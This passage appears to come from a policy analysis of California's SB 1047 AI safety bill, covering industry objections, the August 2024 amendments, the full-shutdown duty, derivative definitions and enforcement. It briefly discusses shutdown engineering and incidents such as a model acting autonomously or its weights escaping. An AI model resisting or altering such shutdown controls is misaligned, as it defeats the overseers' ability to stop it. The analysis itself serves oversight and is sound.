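The other reason was lack of expertise. Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes Claude, wrote on 23 July that the Division and the Attorney General would be defining standards in a fast-moving field without "firsthand experience developing frontier models". The company feared that the Division, depending on its opinions or political agenda, could also harm startups and independent developers. It cited its own experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal set of safety rules. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing the policy and still found many ambiguities when they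 first applied it to a product. The state had no such experience, but neither did most of the companies the bill was meant to regulate, and someone outside a company has to know enough to judge its safety plan.

In July, Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to doing without the Division. He still defended binding rules, arguing that nobody knows "who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they will face.

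### State or federal law

The oldest objection to the bill was that AI safety was a federal matter. CalChamber (2024) and its allies had told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March that Washington was already dealing with AI safety and that SB 1047 would only add to the confusion. By August, this objection made up almost all of OpenAI's case. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August (OpenAI, 2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that the federal government had the expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute it. He warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and listed bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, including one to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. He wrote that states could deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring.

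Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that they belonged in Washington, and he did not mention shutdown. Wiener had told Lofgren that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He had also reminded her that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to the Senate in 2023 that the government license advanced models before release, which is a far stronger power than any in SB 1047.

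Anthropic sided with Wiener on this question. It agreed that national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level" but did not expect Congress to act in time, and it thought California could use the federal institute's guidance. The argument for leaving regulation to Congress depended on Congress acting. The bills Kwon listed would have funded research, training and a testing institute, but as he described them, none would have required a developer to be able to shut down a model.

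Andreessen Horowitz expected years of litigation over whether the bill was constitutional, because courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate trade out of proportion to its local benefits. Its lawyers also found nothing in the bill that required a developer to have a connection with California. They concluded that courts would confine it to developers inside the state, who could escape it by leaving. Wiener said the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was located. The sponsors' summary does not include that condition in its definition of a developer, so he seems to have relied on how courts would read the bill. His answer still weakened the threat to leave, because a company that wanted Californian customers would gain nothing by moving its headquarters to Texas.

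Wiener also recalled that companies had threatened to leave when California passed its privacy law in 2018, but had mostly stayed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Apple and Meta, which had just held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. A company can put pressure on a legislature without moving, by declining to release a product in its jurisdiction.

### Anthropic's letter of July

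Anthropic's letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, differed in kind from the others. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the Legislature made all fifteen changes it listed.

Anthropic's main proposed change was to replace "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sues because a company's precautions look inadequate, with deterrence. Each developer would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol and tell the truth about it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If defects in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability for it, even if a terrorist had carried it out. The company distinguished this from the case of a laptop maker whose product a terrorist uses, because developers can in principle train a model to refuse to help, which a laptop cannot do.

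Anthropic favored deterrence over prescribed safety practices. It argued that these practices were still "wet clay" and that a state that prescribed them too early could lock the industry into poor ones. But deterrence is weaker against very large harms, such as a pandemic, because a company can't pay more than it has. Once damages would bankrupt the company, the threat of larger damages adds nothing. Damages also come too late for the victims.

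In July 2024, Anthropic proposed keeping pre-harm enforcement for three situations: a failure to write, publish or follow a protocol; a materially false statement about one; and "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". None of its fifteen requests was to drop the developer's duty to build a shutdown capability. It objected to courts ordering developers to delete a model's weights, and proposed "full securing" instead, meaning the destruction of all copies except a few kept under high security. Anthropic was therefore prepared to let a court take a dangerous model out of service if the danger was imminent and the model could be brought back.

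One of Anthropic's requests would have removed a shutdown duty, although the company did not present it that way. It wanted to delete the whole section on computing clusters because the section's checks on customers duplicated federal rules. That section also required cloud companies to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train a covered model. Without it, only the developer would have been able to stop a training run.

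Its smaller requests included:

- 15 days to report a safety incident, where the bill allowed 72 hours;
- narrower protection for whistleblowers, covering direct employees and reports of false statements or failure to follow the protocol;
- the end of a rule that required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices;
- an exclusion for American military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm.

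### The August amendments, one by one

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

Before the amendments, a Frontier Model Division under a five-member board would have accredited auditors, issued guidance and received developers' certificates. The amended bill removed the Division. The existing Government Operations Agency would set the compute thresholds from 2027, write binding rules for audits and publish voluntary safety guidance, and a nine-member board would have to approve its regulations and guidance. Developers would send their paperwork to the Attorney General. Anthropic had asked for the Division to be abolished, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about its discretion. But Anthropic had wanted the agency's only power to be raising the thresholds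 so that fewer models were covered, and the amended bill gave the agency much of the Division's work.

Before the amendments, the Attorney General could seek penalties of 10 or 30 percent of the training compute cost for any violation. Under the amended bill, a court could impose those penalties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Flat fines of $50,000 remained for auditors who knowingly broke the rules, developers who retaliated against whistleblowers, and cloud companies that skipped the customer checks. The new limit on penalties was the change closest to Anthropic's main request. The bill was still stricter than Anthropic wanted because the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation before harm occurred. It was also more lenient in one respect, since a developer that failed to write a safety protocol would no longer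 face a fine unless harm or imminent danger followed, and Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce that duty.

The August amendments dropped the requirement that senior officers sign certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers would instead submit ordinary statements of compliance to the Attorney General, and the sponsors could say that the bill contained no criminal penalties. Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic had all objected to the perjury clause. Dropping it had a drawback, because the bill relied on companies to report truthfully about themselves. By the sponsors' account of the remedies, a developer that lied in its statement, without causing harm or imminent danger, risked at most an injunction under the Act.

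Before the August amendments, the bill required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended bill instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards. The old standard concerned how confident the developer had to be about the result, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill defined it only as something less than certainty. The amendments replaced it with a test of the developer's conduct, which courts have long applied in negligence cases. Anthropic had proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had exercised reasonable care. The change probably helped developers, who could now defend themselves by showing what they had done even if the model turned out to be dangerous. Some critics still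 found the new standard too demanding.

Under the old text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new one, regardless of cost. The amendments added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This addressed the fear among startups and open-source developers that they would become liable by adapting somebody else's model. It also met part of a request from Anthropic, which had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The two thresholds would have been the same for a model that cost $100 million, but Anthropic's would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The new condition would have had little effect at first. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so compute prices would have had to fall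 by two-thirds before the condition exempted anyone. Its value to small companies was that it guaranteed them a fixed cost threshold, because the agency could change the compute figure but not the dollar amount.

The amendments also removed a provision in the June text that would have let auditors block a model's release from 2028. Under the amended bill, an auditor would write a report and the developer would publish a redacted version, but the developer would not have to follow the report's recommendations. The sponsors' summary does not include the uniform pricing rule that Anthropic had wanted removed.

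On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". Anthropic thought the greatest benefit was that every large developer would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, since some companies had no such policy and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. The company did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

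Amodei still had several concerns. The agency could shape the audits and auditors would judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, which together might bring back the prescriptive standards that Anthropic had opposed. Cloud companies still had to check their customers, incident reports were still due within 72 hours, and the whistleblower protections were as broad as before. He called the Attorney General's authority to seek injunctions over any part of the bill before harm occurred "a vector for overreach". This authority was the state's most plausible means of stopping a model. Even so, Amodei expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously.

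### Which provisions opponents fought hardest

The objections in four letters are distinct enough to count. Andreessen Horowitz's letter has seven under headings and three more in its introduction. Anthropic's July letter has 15 requests, and OpenAI's has three arguments. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom a veto request that opens with four complaints. The table sorts these 32 points by their main target.

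| Letter | Shutdown | Liability and enforcement | Scope | State agency | Federal or constitutional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic, 23 July | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI, 21 August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| California Chamber of Commerce, September | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

Two of the 32 points are about shutdown, seven are about liability and enforcement, three about scope and two about the agency. These counts are rough. Andreessen Horowitz criticized the Division in its sections on thresholds and open source, so the agency drew more criticism than its column suggests. The table lists Anthropic's objection to deleting weights under enforcement, but it could go under shutdown, which would raise that total to three. Half of the "other" points are Anthropic's detailed requests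 about testing, pricing, customer checks, whistleblowers and incident reports.

The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in long letters to lawmakers, and only Anthropic among the large developers asked in detail for them to be narrowed.

The companies had an obvious reason not to contest the shutdown duty. By July it applied to systems that a developer ran itself, and any company that serves a model from its own machines can already turn it off. Their lawyers focused on who could sue the companies, on what grounds, and how early. Having to be able to stop a model was a small burden as long as the companies decided when to stop it. Nobody in Sacramento was proposing to let an official order a shutdown, so the letters are poor evidence of how the companies would have responded to such a law.

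### Who stayed opposed

The amendments changed Anthropic's position but hardly anyone else's. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition six days after the committee vote. In a *Floor Alert* (2024) sent to Assembly members on 23 August, the California Chamber of Commerce still urged a "no" vote and a national approach, and claimed that no amount of clarification could fix "what is broken at its core". Lofgren and her allies in Congress acknowledged the improvements in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) but remained opposed. Mozilla (2024) stated its concerns again after the bill passed.

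The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and seven other groups, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Bay Area Council, asked Newsom for a veto in a letter that R Street published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They raised a new objection. Earlier drafts had promised CalCompute, a public computing cloud for researchers and startups, but the Legislature had reduced it to a feasibility study when it trimmed the bill to satisfy other critics.

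The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, cited support from startups such as Notion and Imbue and praise from Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Musk was the only head of a major laboratory to support the bill without the reservations Anthropic had expressed.

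In its September veto request, the Chamber still listed "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among the bill's faults, three months after the Assembly had limited developers' shutdown duty to models they controlled.

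## The shutdown requirement in the final bill

Only a few lines of the 26-page bill that Newsom received in September 2024 concerned shutdown. Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown. Section 22603(a)(2) required developers to be able to carry one out before they began training, and section 22603(a)(3)(H) required them to write down when they would do so. Section 22604(a)(6) placed a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters. A company's duties depended on which models and copies the bill covered, and on the word "controlled", which the bill did not define.

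### Covered models, derivatives and critical harms

The bill would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It would also have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Both dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation from 2026.

Developers were to estimate these costs themselves. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *Navigating California’s SB 1047* (2024) that this could create a transparency problem, and another firm, Kilpatrick, warned in *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) that exact costs might be hard to establish.

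A "covered model derivative" was any of four kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that somebody had changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to new tools;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

The critical harms were the four kinds of catastrophe listed in the first draft: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model acting on its own, and anything comparably severe. A covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, and giving precise instructions for a cyberattack was enough. Kilpatrick thought companies might find the last, open-ended kind the most concerning. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

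### What the developer had to be able to do

The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. Because the definition required only that operation stop, a developer could have complied while keeping the model's weights in storage.

*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a marked-up text in which "any" appears beside "all" in the definition of "full shutdown", so the August amendments probably replaced "any" with "all". Under the older wording, a company might have claimed that stopping a training run was by itself a full shutdown.

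Lawyers still disagreed about how much had to stop. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described a shutdown of all the covered models and derivatives in a developer's control, while Covington's blog *Inside Global Tech* described a shutdown of "each covered model". The difference would matter to a company with several large models if only one had a problem, because Gibson Dunn's reading would require the company to turn off the others too. The narrower reading fits the bill better, since the bill required developers to consider the side effects of shutting down "the covered model, or particular covered model derivatives".

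When shutting down a model, a developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. This provision did not forbid a shutdown that would cut off a hospital or a power company, or require the developer to warn them, but it did give the developer some legal cover for shutting a model down in stages.

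The shutdown requirement applied before training began because training was among the activities a developer had to be able to stop. A model can acquire dangerous abilities partway through a months-long run, and a company that had never planned how to interrupt one might hesitate to do so.

### Who decided when to shut down

The bill set no conditions for a shutdown beyond those in the developer's own safety and security protocol. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Kohler, 2024), summarised the duty as the ability to shut down "in the face of a critical harm", but the bill's text contained no such trigger.

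Section 22603(a)(4) would have required the developer to ensure that its protocol "is implemented as written" and to put senior staff in charge of this. A company that had promised to shut down a model if its weights were stolen, but then kept it running, would have broken the law. This would have given companies a reason to write narrow conditions or make them depend on their own judgement. The bill worked against that incentive by requiring protocols to state compliance requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check. It also let a court compare a developer's protocol with those of companies that had comparably powerful models.

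A developer could also change its shutdown conditions. The protocol had to describe how it could be modified, and the developer had to publish the new version within 30 days of a material change. Nothing stopped a company from loosening a condition shortly before it expected to meet that condition, although the Attorney General would have seen the change afterwards. Pillsbury (2024), another law firm, told clients that companies would have to post their shutdown conditions publicly, but the public version could omit trade secrets, confidential information and anything whose publication would endanger the public.

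### "Promptly", "controlled" and the missing drill

The bill did not define "promptly". A developer can refuse new requests to a model within seconds, but moving a hospital's software onto another system could take days. A company that took a week might have argued that it had acted promptly while protecting critical infrastructure, and a court would have had to judge that claim without a time limit in the law.

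The phrase "controlled by a developer" was harder to interpret, because control could mean owning the machines, holding the passwords, or having a contractual right to demand that someone else switch the model off. A developer usually has all of these when it serves a model from its own data centre, but may have only some of them when it works with a cloud provider.

The bill required developers to test their models for danger and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but it did not require them to test the shutdown. Its closest requirements were an annual re-evaluation of the "capabilities" the developer had put in place and, from 2026, an annual independent audit. A company could have re-evaluated a procedure by reading it, and an auditor could have approved one that nobody had tried. Kilpatrick expected that even working out who was qualified to do these audits,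 and to what standard, would be difficult. The Government Operations Agency might have called for a drill in its rules for auditors or its voluntary guidance.

### The ban on using or releasing a dangerous model

Section 22603(c) came closest to forcing a model out of service. It prohibited a developer from using a covered model or derivative, or making one available to the public or to customers, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which leaves the question to a judge.

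The ban did not depend on the shutdown clauses. If a developer had discovered six months after release that its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that no available safeguard prevented this, it would have had to withdraw the model from customers, whatever its shutdown protocol said. But it could have kept training and testing the model, because the ban exempted training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with other laws. A full shutdown would have stopped the training and testing too.

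The final wording also covered a company's private use of its own model. Foley (2024), a law firm, found that the ban in the July version applied to commercial and public use, but that its effect on in-house models was unclear. Under the final text, a developer could not use a dangerous model to write the company's own software, even if no outsider had access to the model.

### Companies that operate computing clusters

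When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the bill's requirements for the cloud company renting out the cluster included being able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The clause applied to running models as well as training them, and the customer's models did not have to be covered ones. Gibson Dunn described it more narrowly, as a shutdown of compute used to train covered models.

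The earliest drafts tied the cluster operator's shutdown duty to an emergency. The final bill did not mention emergencies or require written conditions for a shutdown, so an operator could have built the capability without deciding when to use it. Unlike a developer, the operator would not have had to consider critical infrastructure before cutting off a customer. The bill also gave operators no new right to cut customers off, so a cloud company that stopped a training run because it suspected danger would have had to rely on its contract with the customer for protection against a lawsuit.

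### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $150 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which meets both tests for a covered model. The developer serves the model from its own machines, lets a cloud partner host a copy, and publishes the weights. It also lets a bank fine-tune a copy for $50,000 and runs that copy for the bank.

| Copy or activity | Must a full shutdown stop it? | Reason |
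|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Yes | The definition includes training |
| Copies answering customers on the developer's machines | Yes | Unmodified copies are derivatives, and the developer controls them |
| A copy built into the developer's own chatbot | Yes | A copy combined with other software is a derivative |
| Weights in storage | No | They are not operating |
| The partner's copy, if the developer holds the passwords | Yes | The developer controls it |
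| The partner's copy, if the partner runs it under a licence | Unclear | It depends on the meaning of "controlled" |
| Copies that strangers have downloaded | No | The developer does not control them |
| The bank's fine-tuned copy | Literally, perhaps not | It fits neither definition clearly |

Under a licence, the partner might run the model on its own machines and sell access to its own customers. The developer could not switch that copy off directly, but the contract might let it demand that the partner do so. A judge could reasonably call this control, especially if the contract required shutdown within hours. If the contract allowed 90 days' notice, the developer would have a much weaker claim that it could shut the copy down promptly.

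The cluster operator's duty would not have settled the matter, because it applied to models "under the customer's control", and the partner's customers would only be sending questions to a model that the partner ran. It is therefore not clear that either company would have had to be able to stop this copy. A careful developer could have avoided the problem by writing a short deadline into the licence and keeping a technical means of cutting the partner off.

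The developer could presumably have removed the published weights from its own download page. The definition of full shutdown did not require this, because a file offered for download isn't a model in operation, but the ban on making a dangerous model available did.

According to Kohler, Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who opposed the bill, had argued that other developers would be unlikely to build on models that a full shutdown could disable. In this example, her argument applies to the bank and the partner's customers, whose products depend on machines that someone else can turn off, but not to a company that downloaded the weights. The bank would face much of this risk even without SB 1047, since a supplier can withdraw a hosted model for commercial reasons if its contract allows.

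### The fine-tuned copy that fell between two definitions

The bank's copy is the strangest case, because the developer runs it on its own machines and could stop it as easily as any other. It falls far short of both thresholds for a covered model made by fine-tuning. Because it was fine-tuned, it is neither an unmodified copy nor one changed by other means. That leaves the third kind of derivative, but that kind also required fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, and the bank spent $50,000.

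At the price in this example, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so only fine-tuning that used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, costing $10 million to $30 million, would have produced a derivative of the third kind. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less. The category would have been empty once compute prices had fallen by two-thirds, which thezvi presumed would happen by January 2027.

Under this reading, the bill would have exempted nearly every fine-tuned copy, including those cheaply fine-tuned to remove their safeguards, from the shutdown duty, the ban on dangerous use and the reporting of safety incidents.

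Legal commentary gives this reading limited support. Inside Global Tech also treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if it met the $10 million condition. But it misstated the bill's maximum of 3 × 10^25 operations for such copies as a minimum, so its summary is not a reliable guide to the clause. Gibson Dunn counted copies of covered models as derivatives "whether or not they have been modified", and Pillsbury listed fine-tuned models without any cost condition. The sponsors' summary likewise described a derivative as a copy or modified version. thezvi went further, writing that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. None of these commentaries pointed out the gap.

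The $10 million minimum in the definition of a derivative looks like a drafting mistake from August 2024. Foley's account of the July text included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations and mentioned no minimum cost. The August amendments added the $10 million figure. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explained it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* only as a protection for people with smaller fine-tuning budgets. That protection required the figure only in the definition of a covered model. Including it in the definition of a derivative also released the original developer from responsibility for copies fine-tuned for less than that amount.

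A court could have found more than one reason to apply the bill to fine-tuned copies. The bill required judges to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and excluding almost all fine-tuned copies would have defeated those purposes. The bank's copy might also have qualified under the fourth kind of derivative once the developer combined it with other software, such as a customer-service program. A court could have counted the original training towards the copy's total, which would have made the copy itself a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But that reading would have turned every unmodified copy into a covered model and left the list of derivatives with little purpose. The literal wording would still have favored a developer facing a penalty.

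### What engineers would have needed

Research published since the veto deals mostly with stopping AI on a larger scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that all plans for such a halt require substantial control over compute, for instance through tracking chips or monitoring data centres. Most also rely on early-stage technology. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was much narrower, covering only each developer's own systems, but some of the engineering is the same.

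A developer would first have needed an inventory of copies. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, and research teams, test environments and customers' private deployments may have others. A list that staff update by hand will miss some of them. Software that refuses to load the weights unless the new copy registers itself would be safer. The bill's requirement that developers take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable would also have helped, because a developer that knows which copy did something can find it faster.

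The developer would then have needed control over which programs could run the model. Blocking customers' requests is quick, but the company's own staff and automated agents could still use the model, so this would not have met the definition of a full shutdown. The developer would also have had to end the programs running the model and prevent them from restarting, perhaps by withdrawing the keys that decrypt the weights. The model must not be able to change these controls, a practical concern if the company uses AI to operate its own software.

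*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of several measures. Structured access, in which users reach a model through the developer's systems and never hold the weights, scores high. Security for the weights scores medium, and models that nobody can fine-tune score low. So a developer could have built a dependable shutdown for a model it hosted itself, but would have been less sure that no copy had been stolen. The paper also warns that the spread of models could make them impossible to control.

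Somebody must also have the authority to order a shutdown. The bill required senior staff to be responsible for compliance, and auditors had to assess whether they had real authority. It did not require one of them to be available at night or allow an engineer to act alone. Turning off a major product can cost a company millions of dollars, so a junior employee who sees the warning signs will probably seek approval first. A workable protocol would have named a person on duty and a deputy, and specified the evidence on which either could act without consulting the chief executive.

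The bill did not address restarting after a shutdown. Developers regularly save a model's state during training, so they can resume an interrupted run from the last saved point and lose only the work done since. Restoring a service takes more planning, because customers may have switched to other systems and the engineers must first find out what went wrong. To do that, they will probably need to run the model in isolation, which would, strictly speaking, end the full shutdown. The bill set no minimum duration and did not require anyone's permission to restart, so the developer could have begun such tests as soon as it judged them safe. Before returning the model to customers, it would have had to satisfy itself that the risk was no longer unreasonable, because the ban in section 22603(c) would still have applied.

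## Who could have enforced the final bill, and whether anyone could have ordered a shutdown

Under the final bill, only a court could have ordered a developer to shut down a model, by issuing an injunction after the Attorney General sued under section 22606. The Government Operations Agency would have written regulations for the Board of Frontier Models to approve, but neither body could have brought a case or told a developer what to do with a particular model. The Labor Commissioner could have received employees' complaints.

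### Penalties and injunctions had different conditions

Section 22606 allowed the Attorney General to bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter" and listed what he could recover. Paragraph (a)(1) dealt with civil penalties against developers. It covered only violations that caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", and it applied from 1 January 2026. Paragraph (a)(4) consisted of the words "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no condition and no starting date. (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires, without an order to do anything.)

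If a developer had begun training a covered model in 2025 with no means of shutting it down, and nothing had gone wrong, the bill on its face would have allowed the Attorney General to ask a judge to make the company build a shutdown capability, but not to seek a penalty.

Harms other than critical harms could also have led to penalties. If weak security had let a thief copy a model's weights, the theft alone might have been enough, even if the thief never used them.

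Commentators disagreed about whether the state could sue before anyone was hurt. Anthropic told Newsom that the Attorney General could enforce "the entire bill" by injunction, including before any harm. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in *California SB 1047* that the Attorney General "can only sue the developer after a model or service causes harm". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* took a similar view of lawsuits but added that he could ask a company to stop an operation he found dangerous, probably a loose description of an injunction. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* said civil actions were limited to violations involving harm or an imminent threat, with injunctions also available. IAPP, an association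 of privacy professionals, mentioned injunctions and suits over mass harm without explaining how they related.

Anthropic's reading fits the text best. In the list, the harm condition appears only in the paragraph on penalties. The bill's history also supports this reading, because earlier drafts attached a harm condition to injunctions but not to penalties, and the August amendments reversed this. Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, called the change to injunctions a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. Under that law, he wrote, a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary".

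Calvin's account probably makes the bar sound higher than it would have been for the state. The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) applies when a government seeks an injunction under a law that specifically provides for one, as SB 1047 did. If the government shows that it will probably win its case, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then weigh the actual harms on both sides. The state could have won an order to publish a missing safety protocol without proving much danger, because publishing it would hardly have hurt the developer. It would have needed evidence of danger to win an order turning off the company's main product, because that would have hurt the company badly.

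### What a judge could have ordered

The final bill no longer named full shutdown or the deletion of weights as remedies, but it did not forbid them. An injunction can require almost anything that remedies the violation, and paragraph (a)(7) also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could have ordered a full shutdown as the bill defined it, or something narrower, such as cutting the model off from the internet.

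A shutdown order would have had to follow from a violation, which mattered most for training. The bill's ban on using or releasing a dangerous model exempted training, so the Attorney General could not have relied on it to stop a training run. Stopping a run would have been easier if the developer had skipped something the bill required before training, such as the shutdown capability or the protocol. If the developer had met those requirements and the partly trained model had begun to look dangerous, he would have had to argue that the developer was ignoring its own protocol or had failed in its general duty to take reasonable care.

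The developer's duties also did not apply to products or services to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract with a federal body. A company that supplied the same model to the Pentagon and to the public could have asked a judge to leave the Pentagon's copy running, but the duties would still have applied to every other use.

### What a violation would have cost

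The maximum penalty for a developer was still 10 percent of the price of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. The table applies these rates to a model whose training compute cost $150 million.

| Who broke the rules | First violation | Each later violation | Cap on related violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the $150 million model | $15 million | $45 million | None |
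| Operator of a computing cluster | $50,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Auditor | No clear figure | $100,000 | $10 million |

The auditor's row reflects careless drafting in the bill. The $50,000 limit referred only to a first violation "of Section 22604", which governed cluster operators. The bill also singled out auditors who broke paragraph (6) of the audit rules, but that paragraph required developers to publish the audit report. The ban on knowingly misrepresenting something in a report was in paragraph (7). An auditor who lied would still have faced a penalty, because the bill separately punished auditors who broke the other audit rules intentionally or recklessly. For retaliation against whistleblowers, the final bill borrowed the Labor Code's penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

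A single penalty would have been small next to the revenue of a developer like OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. A $15 million penalty would have equaled about a day and a half of that revenue, and a $45 million penalty less than five days. Five violations, each causing harm or an imminent threat, could have led to penalties of up to $195 million, more than the cost of the training compute. The bill did not specify whether several failures behind one accident would count as one violation or several.

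Damages could have been much larger than penalties because they depend on the size of the harm. The Attorney General could also have sought punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, oppression or fraud. The June draft provided damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final version dropped those words and did not specify who would receive the money. Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules, but the bill preserved existing remedies, so injured people could still have brought negligence cases.

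Two rules would have protected these claims from evasion. A contract that made customers take on the developer's liability in return for access to its model would have been void. A court would also have held related companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would have hindered the state's recovery. The second rule would have covered injunctions as well as money, so a developer could not have escaped an order simply by moving the model to a sister company with no assets.

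### How the Attorney General would have learned of a problem

Before training each model, the developer would have had to publish a redacted safety and security protocol and send the Attorney General the same version. He could have requested the full text, which would have been exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. He would have learned from the protocol what the company promised to do, but little about how the model was behaving.

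The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The first was due within 30 days after the company first used the model for something other than training or testing, or first released it. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. It also had to describe how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including what the officer had read. A false statement no longer amounted to perjury under the bill, but Calvin noted that California already had laws on submitting false documents to public agencies.

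The bill required annual audits from 2026. Auditors would have had access to unredacted material and had to report any violations they found, and the Attorney General could have requested the full report. But the bill set no deadline for completing an audit, and the state's binding rules for audits were not due until 1 January 2027. Hardly any best practices existed in the field, yet the first audits would have had to rely on "best practices for auditors".

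Only incident reports and whistleblowers could have brought urgent news. A developer had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", counted from when it learned of the incident or had facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The definition covered four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or accidental release of the weights, or unauthorised access to them;
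- critical failure of the controls on a model;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A company would have had to report an event only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. A company that didn't want to report could have argued that the increase was too small to demonstrate. If a company reported late and nobody was in danger, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction but not a penalty.

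Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline was "more likely to distract people trying to respond" than to help. That objection is fair if the report has to be a full account, but the bill did not specify what a report had to contain, so a developer could have sent a short notice first and the details afterwards. A 15-day deadline would have made the reports useless for stopping anything quickly.

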